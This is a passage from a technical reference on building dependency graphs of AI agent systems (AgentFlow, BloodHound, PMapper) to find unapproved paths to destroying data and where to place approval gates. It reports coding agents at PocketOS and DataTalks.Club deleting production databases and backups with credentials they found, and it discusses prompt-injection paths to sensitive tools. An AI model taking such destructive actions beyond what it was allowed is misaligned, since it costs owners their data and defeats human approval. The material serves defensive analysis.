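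| Model | The language model behind the agent | GPT-4o for both |
| Capability | A tool, an MCP server or a packaged skill | A web search and an email tool |
| Memory | Stored information that later steps or other agents can read | A session database |
| Control policy | An approval, permission check or similar rule | Approval before each email |

AgentFlow connects these nodes in three graphs:

- **Components:** lines without a direction, which link each agent to its prompt, model, capabilities and memory, and each policy to the agent or capability it covers.
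- **Control flow:** arrows that show where execution can pass from an agent to a capability or to another agent.
- **Data flow:** arrows that show where information can travel, such as from a prompt to an agent, from an agent to a tool's inputs, or in and out of memory.

The control-flow graph is the most useful one for finding possible deletions. Wang and colleagues write each step in it as a triple. The triple (a, ⊥, t) means that agent a can pass control directly to t, which is a capability or another agent. The symbol ⊥ means that no policy applies, and the graph shows this step as a → t. In (a, g, t), policy g guards the step, which the graph shows as a → g → t.

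### The research agent and the email tool

In the paper's example, a user asks the agents to search for recent updates and notify Alice. ResearchAgent can search the web but can't send email, so it can hand the job to OpsAgent, which can. The developer has set the email tool to require approval every time. AgentFlow builds the graph in three stages.

**Extracting facts.** AgentFlow first looks for lines that have a special meaning in the framework, such as those that create an agent or declare a handover. It then traces each name back to its definition. For example, it follows `send_email` in OpsAgent's tool list to the email tool, and from there to the approval setting. It records the results as short facts, such as that ResearchAgent may call the web search, OpsAgent may call the email tool, and an approval policy covers the email tool. AgentFlow recognises 143 kinds of declaration from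 five frameworks.

The second stage combines the facts about each agent. No policy restricts ResearchAgent's use of the search tool, which gives (ResearchAgent, ⊥, WebSearch). For OpsAgent, AgentFlow combines the email call with the approval policy to get (OpsAgent, ApprovalPolicy, SendEmail). It also adds data arrows for prompts, tool inputs and tool results.

**Connecting the agents.** The third stage adds the handover, (ResearchAgent, ⊥, OpsAgent), and its message. Agents can also pass information through memory. If ResearchAgent writes something to the shared session and OpsAgent reads it later, the graph shows a data path through the session.

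The full control path to the email tool is therefore:

ResearchAgent → OpsAgent → ApprovalPolicy → SendEmail

AgentFlow includes every step the code appears to allow, an approach known as over-approximation, because it can't predict whether the model will search, hand over the job or send anything.

The approval setting doesn't show who answers the request. If the developer has written code that approves every email automatically, the graph still contains an approval policy, but the policy doesn't block any emails.

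### How accurate it is

Wang and colleagues searched 5,399 agent programs from GitHub for paths from a prompt to a sensitive tool. They found such paths in 238 programs, or 4.4 per cent, with 4,357 findings in total. The tools at the end of these paths could send something to an outside service in 129 programs, access files in 74, query a database in 42, and run commands or code in 41. Some programs had more than one kind of tool. The researchers didn't count deletions separately, although file, database and command tools can all delete data.

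Two of the researchers checked 100 of the reports by hand and confirmed 73. Of the 27 they rejected, 25 did contain a real path, but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool at the end. Thirteen of these paths ended in tools that read local files without changing or deleting them, seven in read-only database queries, and five in calculators that couldn't run arbitrary code.

A map of deletion paths should include tools that only read, because reading a file can be a step towards an accidental deletion. The PocketOS agent, for example, got its token from a file.

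The researchers also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but no AgentFlow reports, and found nine risks it had missed, so a clean result doesn't prove that no path exists. The main causes of the misses were custom wrappers around commands or groups of tools, tools that the program attached while running, and LangGraph features that the analysis didn't follow.

On 60 sampled programs, AgentFlow also found more than two earlier tools did, recovering a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges, compared with four nodes and no edges for Agent-Wiz and 2.5 nodes and two edges for Agentic Radar. But a larger graph isn't necessarily more accurate, and Wang and colleagues give no error rate for the individual nodes and edges.

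The median analysis took about 14 seconds, and 95 per cent of programs took less than three minutes to analyse. At that speed, a team could redraw the graph whenever the agent's code changes.

### Why the published search ignores approvals

The search behind the 238 programs reports a combination of prompt, agent and tool when information from the prompt can reach the agent, the agent can reach the tool through the control-flow graph, and the agent can supply the tool's inputs.

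The second condition accepts any route, including one through a policy. In the example, OpsAgent can reach the email tool through the approval, so the search treats the tool as reachable, just as it would if no approval were required. This is useful for listing every tool that hostile text might influence, but it doesn't show which tools an agent can use without anyone's approval.

Finding an ungated path requires a stricter search, such as removing the policy nodes and their arrows and then checking what the agent can still reach. In the example, ResearchAgent can still reach the web search and OpsAgent, but neither agent can reach the email tool. If a developer had also given OpsAgent a version of the email tool that doesn't require approval, the search would find that route.

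This search should remove only the policies that are gates and keep the rest as ordinary steps. Wang and colleagues count guardrails and validation rules as control policies, along with human approvals. But an agent can satisfy a rule that checks whether a deletion request names a real disk by supplying a valid name.

To cover accidents, the search should also start from the agent, because an agent can take a destructive step even when its prompt contains no hostile text, as happened at PocketOS.

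### Where AgentFlow's graph ends

Wang and colleagues exclude finished agent products such as Claude Code and agents assembled on low-code platforms such as Dify. Their method needs the source code of a program built with a framework. It does not cover the coding agents in the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deletions.

Even if AgentFlow could analyse a coding agent, its graph might show little more than an agent with an arrow to a shell. Whether a setup is safe depends mostly on the user's files, tokens and cloud accounts that the shell can reach, and AgentFlow has no nodes for these.

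A team has to add the rest:

| Layer | Arrows to add | Where to find the information |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's computer | From each tool to the files, programs and network services it can use | Agent settings, user-account permissions and network rules |
| Credentials | From each readable file to the credentials in it | A search for secrets |
| Permissions | From each credential to the resources it can change or delete | Cloud permission rules and the provider's documentation |
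| Resources | From projects and accounts to the databases and disks in them | An infrastructure inventory |
| Copies | From each resource to the copies that disappear with it | Backup settings and deletion tests |

Tools for some of these layers already exist, because security teams use similar maps to look for routes an attacker might take.

### Cloud permission graphs

Reading a cloud account's permission rules one user at a time can be misleading, because one identity can sometimes act through another. In AWS, permissions belong to users and to roles, which are identities that a person or program can take on temporarily.

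The open-source tool Principal Mapper (PMapper) represents an AWS account's users and roles as a directed graph, according to its project page. A link from one to another means that the first can obtain the second's credentials, and PMapper follows these links when it works out who can do what.

The DEF CON security conference's listing for *Principal Mapper (PMapper)* describes a user who isn't allowed to read a file in S3 but can start a server with a role that is allowed to. PMapper reports that the user can get the file this way. Similarly, an agent's own token may not have permission to delete a database, but if the agent can start a server with a role that does, the database belongs in the agent's blast radius.

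Steringer (2021) reports in *Tool Release* that PMapper simulates AWS's permission rules on the user's own computer. A team can therefore check, without sending a deletion request, who could delete a database. The 2021 version also covers organisation-wide limits and rules attached to certain resources, which Steringer lists as storage buckets, encryption keys and two messaging services. He doesn't mention rules attached to backup stores, so a team would need to check those separately.

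ramimac.me's *An AWS IAM Security Tooling Reference [2024]* (2024) points to a more recently maintained version of PMapper. It also describes AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, which identifies resources that a company shares with outsiders. This tool is less relevant here because an agent often works with a credential from inside the company.

BloodHound, made by the security company SpecterOps, draws similar maps, mainly for Microsoft's identity systems. SpecterOps' *BloodHound Glossary* defines an attack path as a chain of "abusable privileges and user behaviors". An accident needs no attacker, but it can follow the same chain, and three points from BloodHound's design are useful when drawing one:

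- **Arrows should follow access.** SpecterOps' *OpenGraph Graph Theory* draws the arrow from a user to a group, because members gain the group's permissions. On an agent map, the arrow goes from a file to the token in it, because anyone who can read the file can get the token.
- **Separate pairs don't make a path.** The same guide compares the graph to a map of one-way streets, where a driver can get across town only if the streets connect. A map of PocketOS that had one arrow from the agent to its shell and another from the token to the disk would show no route between them. It would also need arrows from the shell to the file and from the file to the token.
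- **Permissions can combine.** SpecterOps' *Traversable Edges* describes two permissions that give no control separately but together allow an attack called DCSync. BloodHound therefore adds a new arrow for the combination. Deletion protection on a database works similarly. One permission lets an agent turn the protection off and another lets it delete an unprotected database, so an agent with both can delete the protected one.

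BloodHound 8.0 introduced OpenGraph, which lets users add data from other systems. Help Net Security's *BloodHound 8.0 debuts with major upgrades in attack path management* names GitHub, Snowflake and Microsoft SQL Server as examples. A team could use OpenGraph to add agents, tokens and backups. Robbins (2025), in *Attack Graph Model Design Requirements and Examples*, warns that users must design the data model themselves, including what each arrow means. SpecterOps' guide adds that BloodHound's pathfinding page doesn't support custom nodes, so users must write their own queries.

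### An inventory of what exists

A permission map is incomplete if the team has forgotten about a database or an account. Cartography, an open-source project, collects resources and their relationships from dozens of services, including AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub, and puts them in a graph database. Its intended uses include finding out which identities can access which data stores and what permissions the AI agents in production have. The first example in Cartography's *Usage Tutorial* lists the RDS databases in each AWS account, which is a sensible place to start.

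Cartography also records OpenAI and Anthropic API keys, and AI components that it detects in container images, the packages companies use to run software in the cloud. These records may help find agents deployed on a company's servers, but they are less likely to reveal a coding agent running on a developer's laptop.

Railway isn't on its list of supported services, so PocketOS would itself have had to add its Railway disks and tokens to the graph. AWS Backup, Amazon's service for managing backups centrally, isn't listed either. A team that relies on an inventory like this should check that every provider it uses, including the one that holds its backups, appears in the results.

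### Searching for secrets

A cloud inventory may show that a token exists, but not that somebody has saved it in a project folder. The team has to search the files to find that out.

It is best to search from the agent's own user account, because that account determines which files the agent can open. Searching only the files related to the agent's task can miss credentials like the PocketOS token, which was in an unrelated file.

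The search should therefore include:

- settings files, including old copies and backups of them
- the home folder, where command-line clients often save logins
- environment variables, which programs use to pass settings and passwords to each other
- command histories and logs
- Terraform state files, which can contain database passwords

An agent on a cloud server may not need a credentials file, since the server can often supply credentials for its own role to the programs running on it.

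Software that searches for credentials looks for recognisable patterns, such as the fixed letters at the start of many AWS access keys. It can miss an ordinary password, which has no fixed format, so a person should also read the settings files, especially any that contain a database address.

After finding a credential, the team also has to find out what it can do, and its name or original purpose may be misleading. A search would have found PocketOS's token, but the company would still have had to look up its scope with Railway. Until the team has checked a credential's scope, it is safest to assume that the credential can do everything its owner can.

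The map should record each credential's location, owner and scope, but leave out the secret itself. Otherwise the team would create one file that gives an agent access to everything on the map.

### Adding the backups

A permission graph can make backups look safer than they are. If a role has permission to delete a database but not its backups, a permission search will show the backups as out of reach, even when they are tied copies that disappear with the database.

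The dependency graph needs an arrow from each resource to every copy that is lost when that resource is deleted. Permission rules don't contain this information, so it has to come from the provider's documentation and a deletion test.

Some settings need arrows as well. For example, setting an RDS database's backup retention to zero removes its automated snapshots, so permission to change that setting is effectively permission to delete them. Encryption keys also need arrows, because if the database and its backups use the same key, losing it makes all of them unreadable.

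### Other ways to describe an agent

Some research on mapping agents builds on the bill of materials, a list of the parts in a product. Software companies already use such lists to track the packages in their programs. An agent bill of materials also lists the agents, prompts, models, tools and memory.

The connections between an agent system's components matter as much as the list of components, because a list alone can't show which agent can use which tool. Wang and colleagues generated bills of materials for 98 of 100 sampled programs, with 2,295 components and 1,008 relationships. A tool from the company Trusera listed 3,615 items from the same sample but no relationships.

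Three other projects from 2026 describe agents for different purposes:

| Project | What it records | Where the information comes from | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFlow | Agents, tools, prompts, models, memory and policies | Source code | Whether information from a prompt can reach a sensitive tool |
| Agentproof | The steps of a workflow, including tools and human reviews | Workflow definitions | Faulty steps, missing human reviews and the order of events |
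| AgentRiskBOM | Tools, autonomy, credential scope, approvals and logging | What the team declares | Risky settings and changes between versions |
| Agent-BOM | Tools and memory, plus the goals, decisions and actions of a run | Records of live runs | How a harmful action came about |

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the stricter search described above. Its program extracts workflows from four frameworks and runs six checks on their structure, such as whether every route can reach an end. One check looks for a human step anywhere in the workflow, so a workflow can pass even if the human step is on a different branch from the dangerous tool.

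An optional version is much better suited to finding ungated paths. The user names the sensitive tools. Agentproof then removes all the human steps and tests whether the workflow can still reach any of those tools. If it can, there is a path that no person has to approve.

The result depends on Agentproof identifying human steps correctly. In LangGraph workflows, it looks for the word "human" in the step's name, so it would miss a review called "manager_approval" and might treat a step called "human_resources_lookup" as a review.

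Agentproof can also check the order of events, but users need to write these rules carefully. One sample rule for software deployments requires an approval between one deployment and the next, which allows the approval to come after the deployment it is meant to authorise. A similar rule for deletions would not protect the data, because it could be gone before anyone approved the deletion.

Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows they had written themselves. Five had structural faults, and ten had no human step. They point out that these figures show what the tool can detect, not how common the problems are.

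**AgentRiskBOM** (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) introduces a form in which a team declares what its agent may do. It is the only one of the four with specific fields for a credential's scope, where the team stores it and how often they replace it. The risk category for destructive tools also calls for approval gates and evidence that the team can undo a change. Dutta and Moharir filled in the form for 13 open-source agents, including coding agents such as Aider and Cline.

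They also use it to look for "authority drift", a change in what an agent can do from one version to the next. They made 33 changes to the completed forms, such as adding a tool or removing an approval, and their software detected all 33. The check is useful before a release, but the test was fairly easy because every change was to a field that the software compares. The software wouldn't detect a new token that nobody had declared.

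The form will also contain any mistakes made by the person who fills it in. PocketOS, for example, might well have described its token as one for managing domains. Checking the form against the results of a secret search and the provider's permission rules would be more reliable than using the form alone.

*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes Agent-BOM, a graph for investigating what happened during an agent's run. One of its two layers contains fairly stable parts such as models, tools and long-term memory. The other contains events from the run, such as the agent's goal, its decision, the resulting action and whether anyone confirmed it. Li and colleagues built these graphs from runs of the agent OpenClaw and tested them on four attack scenarios.

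Each of their audit rules has four parts. An investigator picks a suspicious point in the graph, traces back to its source, traces forward to its effects, and then checks whether the whole path meets the conditions for a violation. After an accidental deletion, an investigator could use the same method to find out where a token came from and whether somebody approved the request. That would be better evidence than the agent's own explanation, which Crane asked for.

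The published rules mainly cover attacks. The rule for tool misuse applies only if untrusted information or abnormal feedback influenced the action. An ordinary error message might count as abnormal feedback, but if an agent deleted data because of a bad guess that neither had influenced, the rule wouldn't flag the deletion. Li and colleagues also state that Agent-BOM doesn't aim to ensure that an agent chooses the right action, so it can help explain a loss, but preventing one requires another system.

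### What a map can miss

A map that shows every possible path will include some that can't occur in practice. Agentproof, for example, assumes that a workflow can take every branch, and Xavier and colleagues haven't measured how many false alarms this causes in its checks on the order of events. False alarms take time to review, and a team that sees too many may start ignoring alarms altogether. But a false alarm is less harmful than a map that omits a path to the only copy of a database.

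Missing connections in the graph are hard to spot because a program may choose its tools while running, and an MCP server can change the tools it offers without any change to the agent's code. A shell is the extreme case. It can run too many commands to list, so it is more practical to assume that it can do whatever its user account, network connection and readable credentials allow.

An agent can also come across credentials while it works. A command may print a password in an error message, or another agent may include a token when it hands over a task. A search done beforehand won't find these, so the map may omit some of the agent's access. The team can reduce this gap by searching logs and memory after real runs and adding any credentials it finds to the map.

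The map can also go out of date without any change to the agent's code, because somebody may create a token, broaden a role or turn off a backup. Redrawing the map with each software release won't catch these changes, so the team also needs to repeat the secret search and the permission checks on a schedule. The mapping software needs updating too. Wang and colleagues note that AgentFlow has to keep up with changes in the frameworks it reads.

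An arrow based on an agent's access can stay accurate for longer than one based on a Terraform state file. At DataTalks.Club, the resources that Terraform would destroy changed within an hour, when the agent replaced the state file. A graph based on the first state file would have shown only the duplicates at risk. The agent's AWS access was broad enough to delete the course platform the whole time, so an arrow based on that access would have been correct before and after the replacement.

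## Finding ungated paths and single points of total loss

A team can use a dependency graph to check whether an agent could destroy data without passing a gate, and to find the smallest number of credentials needed to destroy every copy of that data. Both are hard to work out by eye on a large graph, especially when a deletion requires several things at once, such as a token and a network connection.

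The following method is this reference's own construction from standard graph methods, and nobody has tested it on a real company's systems. It has four steps:

1. Remove everything guarded by a real gate and find what the planner can still reach.
2. Search again, adding a node only when the planner has everything needed to get it.
3. Work out which sets of credentials can destroy every copy of the data.
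4. Find the smallest set of new gates that would separate the planner from the data.

### A graph based on PocketOS

The worked example is a simplified version of the PocketOS deletion with ten nodes. Each line in the table is a rule. Once the planner has everything in the second column, it also gets what is in the third. Having a tool, file or credential means being able to use it, and having a volume or backup means being able to destroy it.

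| Rule | Needs | Gives | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Shell | None |
| 2 | Shell | Project files | None |
| 3 | Project files | Account token | None |
| 4 | Shell | Railway's API | None |
| 5 | Shell | Administrator's dashboard login | A code on a person's phone |
| 6 | API and account token | Production volume | None |
| 7 | Dashboard login | Production volume | None, but a 48-hour wait |
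| 8 | Production volume | Scheduled backups | None |
| 9 | API and account token | Scheduled backups | None |
| 10 | Railway's internal credential | Off-site backups | None |

Rule 8 covers the backups that disappear with the volume, and Rule 9 covers a direct request to delete them. Railway says customers can delete backups manually, and an account token covers everything the account holder may do, so the example assumes the token can delete backups too.

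The graph also rests on these assumptions:

- The agent could run shell commands without approval, which Crane hasn't confirmed.
- The agent had the volume's identifier or could look it up.
- The administrators used two-factor authentication, and the agent couldn't read their phones or use a browser in which somebody had already logged in.
- The scheduled backups count as lost once the volume is deleted, even if Railway had only hidden them.
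- No customer credential can delete the off-site backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say who can.
- Nobody deletes records through the database itself, which would need more rules.

The graph leaves out PocketOS's three-month-old copy because it was too old to replace the live data, though NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026) describes it as a full backup. A team should decide how much recent work it can tolerate losing, then count only the copies new enough to stay within that limit.

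### Step 1: what the planner can reach

Only rule 5 has a gate, so the first step removes it. The search then starts at the planner and follows the remaining arrows until it finds no new nodes. For now, a rule with two needs counts as two arrows, so rule 6 becomes two arrows to the volume, one from the API and one from the token.

The search reaches the shell, the project files, the API, the token, the volume and the scheduled backups, but not the dashboard login, Railway's internal credential or the off-site backups.

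This search finds every path on the graph, so if it doesn't reach the volume, no combination of the listed rules can delete the volume. But the search can raise false alarms. If PocketOS had removed the token from its files, for example, the search would still reach the volume through the API, even though Railway rejects deletion requests without a valid token.

### Step 2: rules that need several things

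The second step avoids that false alarm with forward chaining, a standard method from logic programming. It applies a rule only when the planner already has everything the rule needs, and repeats until nothing changes. If R₀ contains only the planner, each round produces a new set:

Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ plus every node v for which some ungated rule gives v and needs only nodes in Rₖ

| Round | Rules that apply for the first time | What the planner gains |
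|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Shell |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | Project files and API |
| 3 | 3 | Account token |
| 4 | 6 and 9 | Production volume and scheduled backups |
| 5 | 8 | Nothing new |

In the original setup, this gives the same answer as the first search. But if PocketOS had removed the token from its files, forward chaining would have stopped after the second round without reaching the volume.

A directed hypergraph is a graph whose arrows can start from several nodes at once. *On the Complexity of Hyperpath and Minimal Separator Enumeration in Directed Hypergraphs* (Kurita and Mann, 2025) defines reachability in these graphs the same way as the rounds above. The search is fast even on a large graph because a program can count the things each rule still requires, lower the count whenever the planner gains one of them, and apply the rule when the count reaches zero.

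Instead of removing rule 5, a team can model a gate by writing that the dashboard login needs both the shell and the code on the phone. If no rule gives the planner the code, forward chaining cannot reach the login. If somebody later forwards those codes to an inbox the agent can read, the team adds a rule for the inbox, and forward chaining then reaches the login despite the gate.

Forward chaining assumes that the planner keeps whatever it gains. But a token may expire before the agent uses it, or the agent may delete a file that a later command needs. The method can therefore still overstate the danger, though by less than the first search.

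### Why checking tools one at a time fails

Teams often approve tools and permissions separately. In the example, deleting anything requires both a token and a way to send it to the API, so a reviewer could reasonably judge each one harmless on its own. An agent with both can delete the volume and its backups.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the general point with three nodes. Write cl(A) for everything that forward chaining reaches from a starting set A, and suppose that u₁ and u₂ together give a forbidden result f:

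- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Each starting set is safe alone, but combining them is unsafe. More checks on u₁ and u₂ individually won't help, because neither is faulty.

This can't happen in a plain graph, where each rule has only one precondition. An agent with two capabilities can then reach only what it could reach with one or the other alone. Checking each capability separately would therefore be enough if each check followed every path to its end, which many reviews don't do.

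Spera acknowledges that the mathematics was already known in logic programming and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. The paper's contribution is to apply the mathematics to agents' tools. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about agents connected to several MCP servers, and calls it an open problem to prove that safety survives such combinations.

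Joint dependencies also seem to be common. Spera looked for them in 900 trajectories, which are records of the tools used to complete a task, and reports at least one in 42.6 per cent:

| Dataset | Share with a joint dependency | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 47.4% | 43.1–51.8% |
| TaskBench | 36.5% | 31.9–41.3% |
| Both | 42.6% | 39.4–45.8% |

The dependency labels are less reliable for ToolBench, where an automated rule inferred them, than for TaskBench, which supplies its own. Two people checked a tenth of the ToolBench sample and agreed well with each other, scoring 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their agreement doesn't show how often the rule was right, and Spera concedes that the rule may systematically count too many dependencies or too few. The intervals account only for sampling variation, not labelling errors.

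One team processed both datasets. The paper mentions validation on four benchmarks in one place, but its results list two of them as pending.

The 42.6 per cent figure also counts dependencies of every kind, most of which have nothing to do with deletion. In Spera's example of a travel assistant, the software can compare prices only after it has the user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search. The figure is a reason to expect joint rules when drawing a graph and to use a search that can handle them, but it does not measure the share of tasks that are dangerous.

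### Step 3: credentials that can destroy every copy

The first two steps show what the planner can destroy now. The third shows how close the company is to losing everything if another credential is left where the planner can reach it.

For each copy i of the data, let Kᵢ be the set of credentials that can destroy it. The team can find these sets by forward chaining, starting with one credential and a connection to the API and noting which copies would be lost. This includes copies destroyed indirectly, such as backups deleted along with their volume.

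A set H of credentials can destroy everything if it contains at least one member of every Kᵢ. Such a set is called a hitting set, and the size of the smallest one is the minimum number of credentials that can cause a total loss. A single credential is enough exactly when it appears in every Kᵢ.

In the example:

- K for the production volume = {account token, dashboard login}
- K for the scheduled backups = {account token, dashboard login}
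- K for the off-site backups = {Railway's internal credential}

The account token is in the first two sets, so it could destroy both recent copies that PocketOS could restore itself. It isn't in the third set, and destroying all three copies would take at least two credentials, such as the account token and Railway's internal one. That fits what happened in April, when only Railway could restore the recent data.

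A team should therefore run the test twice, first for the copies it controls and then with the provider's copies included. The second result is less certain because a customer can't inspect the provider's credentials. If one internal Railway credential could delete volumes, scheduled backups and off-site backups, it would belong to all three sets, and the smallest hitting set would have one member.

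A provider can also be wrong about what its own credentials give access to. In October 2026, an attacker got a credential from one of Railway's build servers, which turn customers' code into running software. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), Railway meant the credential to authorise only completing builds, but the internal system that scheduled build tasks also accepted it. The attacker used it to read records of other customers' builds, and Railway believes they wanted credentials for AI services. This was a deliberate attack rather than a deletion, but it is a good reason not to assume that an internal credential works only where its owner intended.

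Having no shared credential doesn't mean the copies are well separated. Suppose the booking site has three copies:

| Copy | Credentials that can destroy it |
|---|---|
| Live database | Cloud token, founder's login |
| Snapshot | Founder's login, backup key |
| Export | Backup key, cloud token |

No single credential can destroy all three, but any two together can. If the founder saves two credentials in the same settings file, an agent that reads the file can delete all three.

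Finding the smallest hitting set can take a very long time when there are many credentials and copies, but it is easy for a small company. With ten credentials, a script can try each one alone, then the 45 pairs, and so on, through at most 1,023 sets.

The test needs to change if destroying some copy takes two credentials together, such as the logins of two employees. The team can then use forward chaining to test whether each set of credentials leads to the loss of every copy. To check that a set has no unnecessary members, the team repeats the test with each member removed in turn. Spera classes this check as computationally hard, but the paper's own search algorithm can do it quickly, with one run for the full set and one for each member.

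### Step 4: where to put the gates

The fourth step is to find the smallest set of rules that, if gated, would separate the planner from the data. In a plain graph, this set is a minimum cut, which standard software can find quickly. Its size equals the largest number of routes from the planner to the data that have no arrows in common.

In the example, every route starts with the arrow from the planner to the shell, so one gate there would be enough, but a person would then have to approve every command. If the team rules that out, a plain graph has two separate routes from the shell to the volume, one through the files and the token and the other through the API, so the plain method calls for two gates. With joint rules, one gate is enough, because a deletion request needs both the token and the API.

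Any of five rules could hold that single gate:

| Gate on | Protects the volume? | Still works if the shell finds the token somewhere else? | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: use of the shell | Yes | Yes | Every command waits |
| Rule 2: reading project files | Yes | No | The agent can't read the code without approval |
| Rule 3: getting the token from the files | Yes | No | Changes to web domains wait |
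| Rule 4: access to the API | Yes | Yes | Every request to Railway waits |
| Rule 6: deleting the volume | Yes | Yes | Only volume deletions wait |

Each of these five options needs only one gate, so the number of gates can't be used to choose between them. Gating rule 6 looks best because it interrupts the least work and applies wherever the agent found the token. But it leaves rule 9 open, so the agent could still delete the scheduled backups directly. A team that also wants to protect the backups should gate both rules.

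The table also shows that the gates should stop deletions without stopping useful work. *Directed Reachability-Preserving Minimum Edge Cut* (Duan, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem, finding the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal cuts off one node while keeping another reachable. The first node could be a production volume and the second a staging deployment. Duan proves that the problem is NP-hard even for some quite restricted graphs, so no known method is fast for every large case.

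Joint rules cause a similar difficulty. Kurita and Mann list minimum cut among the problems that are easy in ordinary directed graphs but NP-complete in directed hypergraphs. In practice, good software can often still solve these problems. In *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems*, Barrère, Hankin and colleagues (2019) worked on a problem with the same mathematical form. They gave each component of an industrial system a weight and looked for the set with the lowest total weight whose failure would stop the system. They turned the graph into a logical formula and gave it to a solver with the weights. The solver handled networks with thousands of nodes in seconds.

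One of their small examples shows why the fewest changes may not have the lowest total cost. Disabling one software component would stop the machine at a cost of 5, but disabling two sensors would stop it for less. Similarly, two gates on rare deletions may take less of a team's time than one gate on every shell command.

With only ten rules, the team can try a gate on each rule, then on each pair, and rerun forward chaining after each change, without needing a solver.

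### The graph after three repairs

The same four steps can be used to compare possible repairs. The example below covers a narrower token, a delay before deletions and a backup under a separate credential.

With a token limited to staging, the planner could not reach the production volume or its backups, assuming Railway would reject the token even if staging and production shared a volume identifier. But PocketOS probably needed a production token for its domains, and the deletion in the example would still have worked with that token.

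The second repair, which Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May, is a 48-hour wait before a volume deletion made through the API takes effect. The deletion needs nobody's approval, so the wait isn't a gate, and removing rule 6 from the graph would make the volume look safer than it is.

It is more accurate to give each rule a delay and work out the earliest time at which the planner could destroy each copy. If a rule has delay d, its result can't arrive until d hours after the last thing it needs:

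time of the result = d + the latest time among the rule's needs

If several rules give the same result, the earliest one counts. The agent gets the API and the token almost at once, so the volume now has a time of 48 hours. The scheduled backups still have a time of zero because rule 9 lets the agent delete them directly. Abdelwahab says Railway also delayed the deletion of backups when their volume is deleted, but he doesn't mention direct requests to delete backups, so the example assumes that those take effect immediately.

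A missing rule can change the result. Railway told a customer in May that the 48-hour window doesn't cover wiping a volume. If an account token can wipe a volume through the API, the graph needs a zero-delay rule for that action, and the time for the volume goes back to zero.

The third repair is a nightly backup exported to another provider, with a login that the agent can't reach. Railway recommends these exports, which it calls logical dumps, and describes them as the backup layer that the customer controls end to end. The export adds a copy to the graph with its own set K = {export login}.

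The table gives the results, leaving out the off-site backups that only Railway can restore.

| Setup | Can the planner destroy the volume? | Can it destroy the scheduled backups? | Fewest credentials that destroy every copy | Can the planner get them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | At once | At once | 1 (account token) | Yes |
| Staging token | No | No | 1 (dashboard login) | No |
| Production token | At once | At once | 1 (production token) | Yes |
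| Account token with a 48-hour delay | After 48 hours, unless somebody cancels | At once | 1 (account token) | Yes, but the volume survives for 48 hours |
| Account token with a separate export | At once | At once | 2 (account token and export login) | No |
| Production token, delay and export | After 48 hours, unless somebody cancels | At once | 2 (production token and export login) | No |

The staging token prevents the accident in the example, but an administrator could still destroy both copies with one login. The export leaves a copy that is at most about a day old even if the agent deletes everything else, though it doesn't keep the service running.

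Including the off-site backups raises each number in the fourth column by one, as long as Railway's internal credential can't delete any of the other copies.

The export helps only while the agent cannot get its login. If the nightly job runs on Railway and keeps the login in the project's settings, an account token may be able to read it, since the account holder can. If so, that adds a rule under which the API and the account token together give the export login, and the planner can destroy all three copies. The smallest hitting set would shrink from two credentials to one, even though nobody changed the export or its permissions.

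### Risk scores

Some other methods give each agent a number instead of looking for a path to the data. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for financial institutions, which keep inventories of the models they use. Their graph contains only agents, with an arrow from each agent to those that use its output. If an agent fails a behavioural test, the agents that depend on it get a higher score:

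composite score = the agent's own risk + 15 × failed agents upstream + 5 × blocked agents upstream

In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation of 17 agents, a reporting tool with a score of 4.8 had one failed agent and two blocked agents upstream. Each failed agent added 15 points and each blocked agent added 5, so the tool's composite score was 4.8 + 15 + 10 = 29.8. Narayanan and Nagaraj chose these penalties by hand, and different penalties could change the ranking of the agents even if the systems stayed the same.

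Narayanan and Nagaraj use a reachability test, not this score, to decide which agents to stop. An agent is blocked if any agent upstream of it has failed. In the simulation, one agent's failure blocked the six agents that depended on it directly or indirectly, while the other ten kept working. They kept the score out of this decision because a choice of penalties shouldn't determine which agents are taken out of service. With a cut-off of 15 penalty points, for example, three blocked agents upstream would count as much as one failed agent.

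For PocketOS, a graph showing only agents would have had one node and no arrows. It would have left out the token, the volume and the backups.

The agent's own risk score does take its tools into account:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the greatest harm a wrong output could do. Autonomy runs from 1 to 5. Suppose a coding agent has an autonomy of 4 and one tool that can make irreversible changes, which is worth 5 points. If its owner thinks the agent can affect only staging and sets the impact at 3, R is 0.6 × (4 × 3) + 0.4 × 5 = 9.2, in the lowest of three risk tiers. If the owner knows the agent can delete the production database and sets the impact at 10, R is 26, near the top of the middle tier.

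The owner therefore has to know what the agent can reach before scoring it. PocketOS didn't know that its token could delete volumes, so it might well have chosen the lower number. Moving the token out of the agent's reach wouldn't change the score unless the owner also revised the impact rating.

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, combines scores with reachability. Like Spera, he argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses what they can do together. His graph again contains only agents, with an arrow between two of them if they can influence each other and a risk measure reaches a chosen threshold. The measure multiplies a value based on how far apart their resources are in the company's structure by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. Raising the threshold can remove an arrow even though the agents can still influence each other, so a missing arrow doesn't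 prove that a deletion is impossible. Parisel describes the measure as a way to assess configurations, not as evidence that data flows along an arrow.

Scores help a team decide where to look first. A bank with hundreds of agents can't examine them all in a week, so it makes sense to start with those that can move money or delete records. Reachability is better for deciding whether to connect a particular agent to production. It gives a path that an engineer can check and then break, but not the likelihood that the agent will take it. Two agents may have the same path to a database while one runs a thousand times a day and the other once a year. The team should close both paths, and a score could reasonably put the busier agent first.

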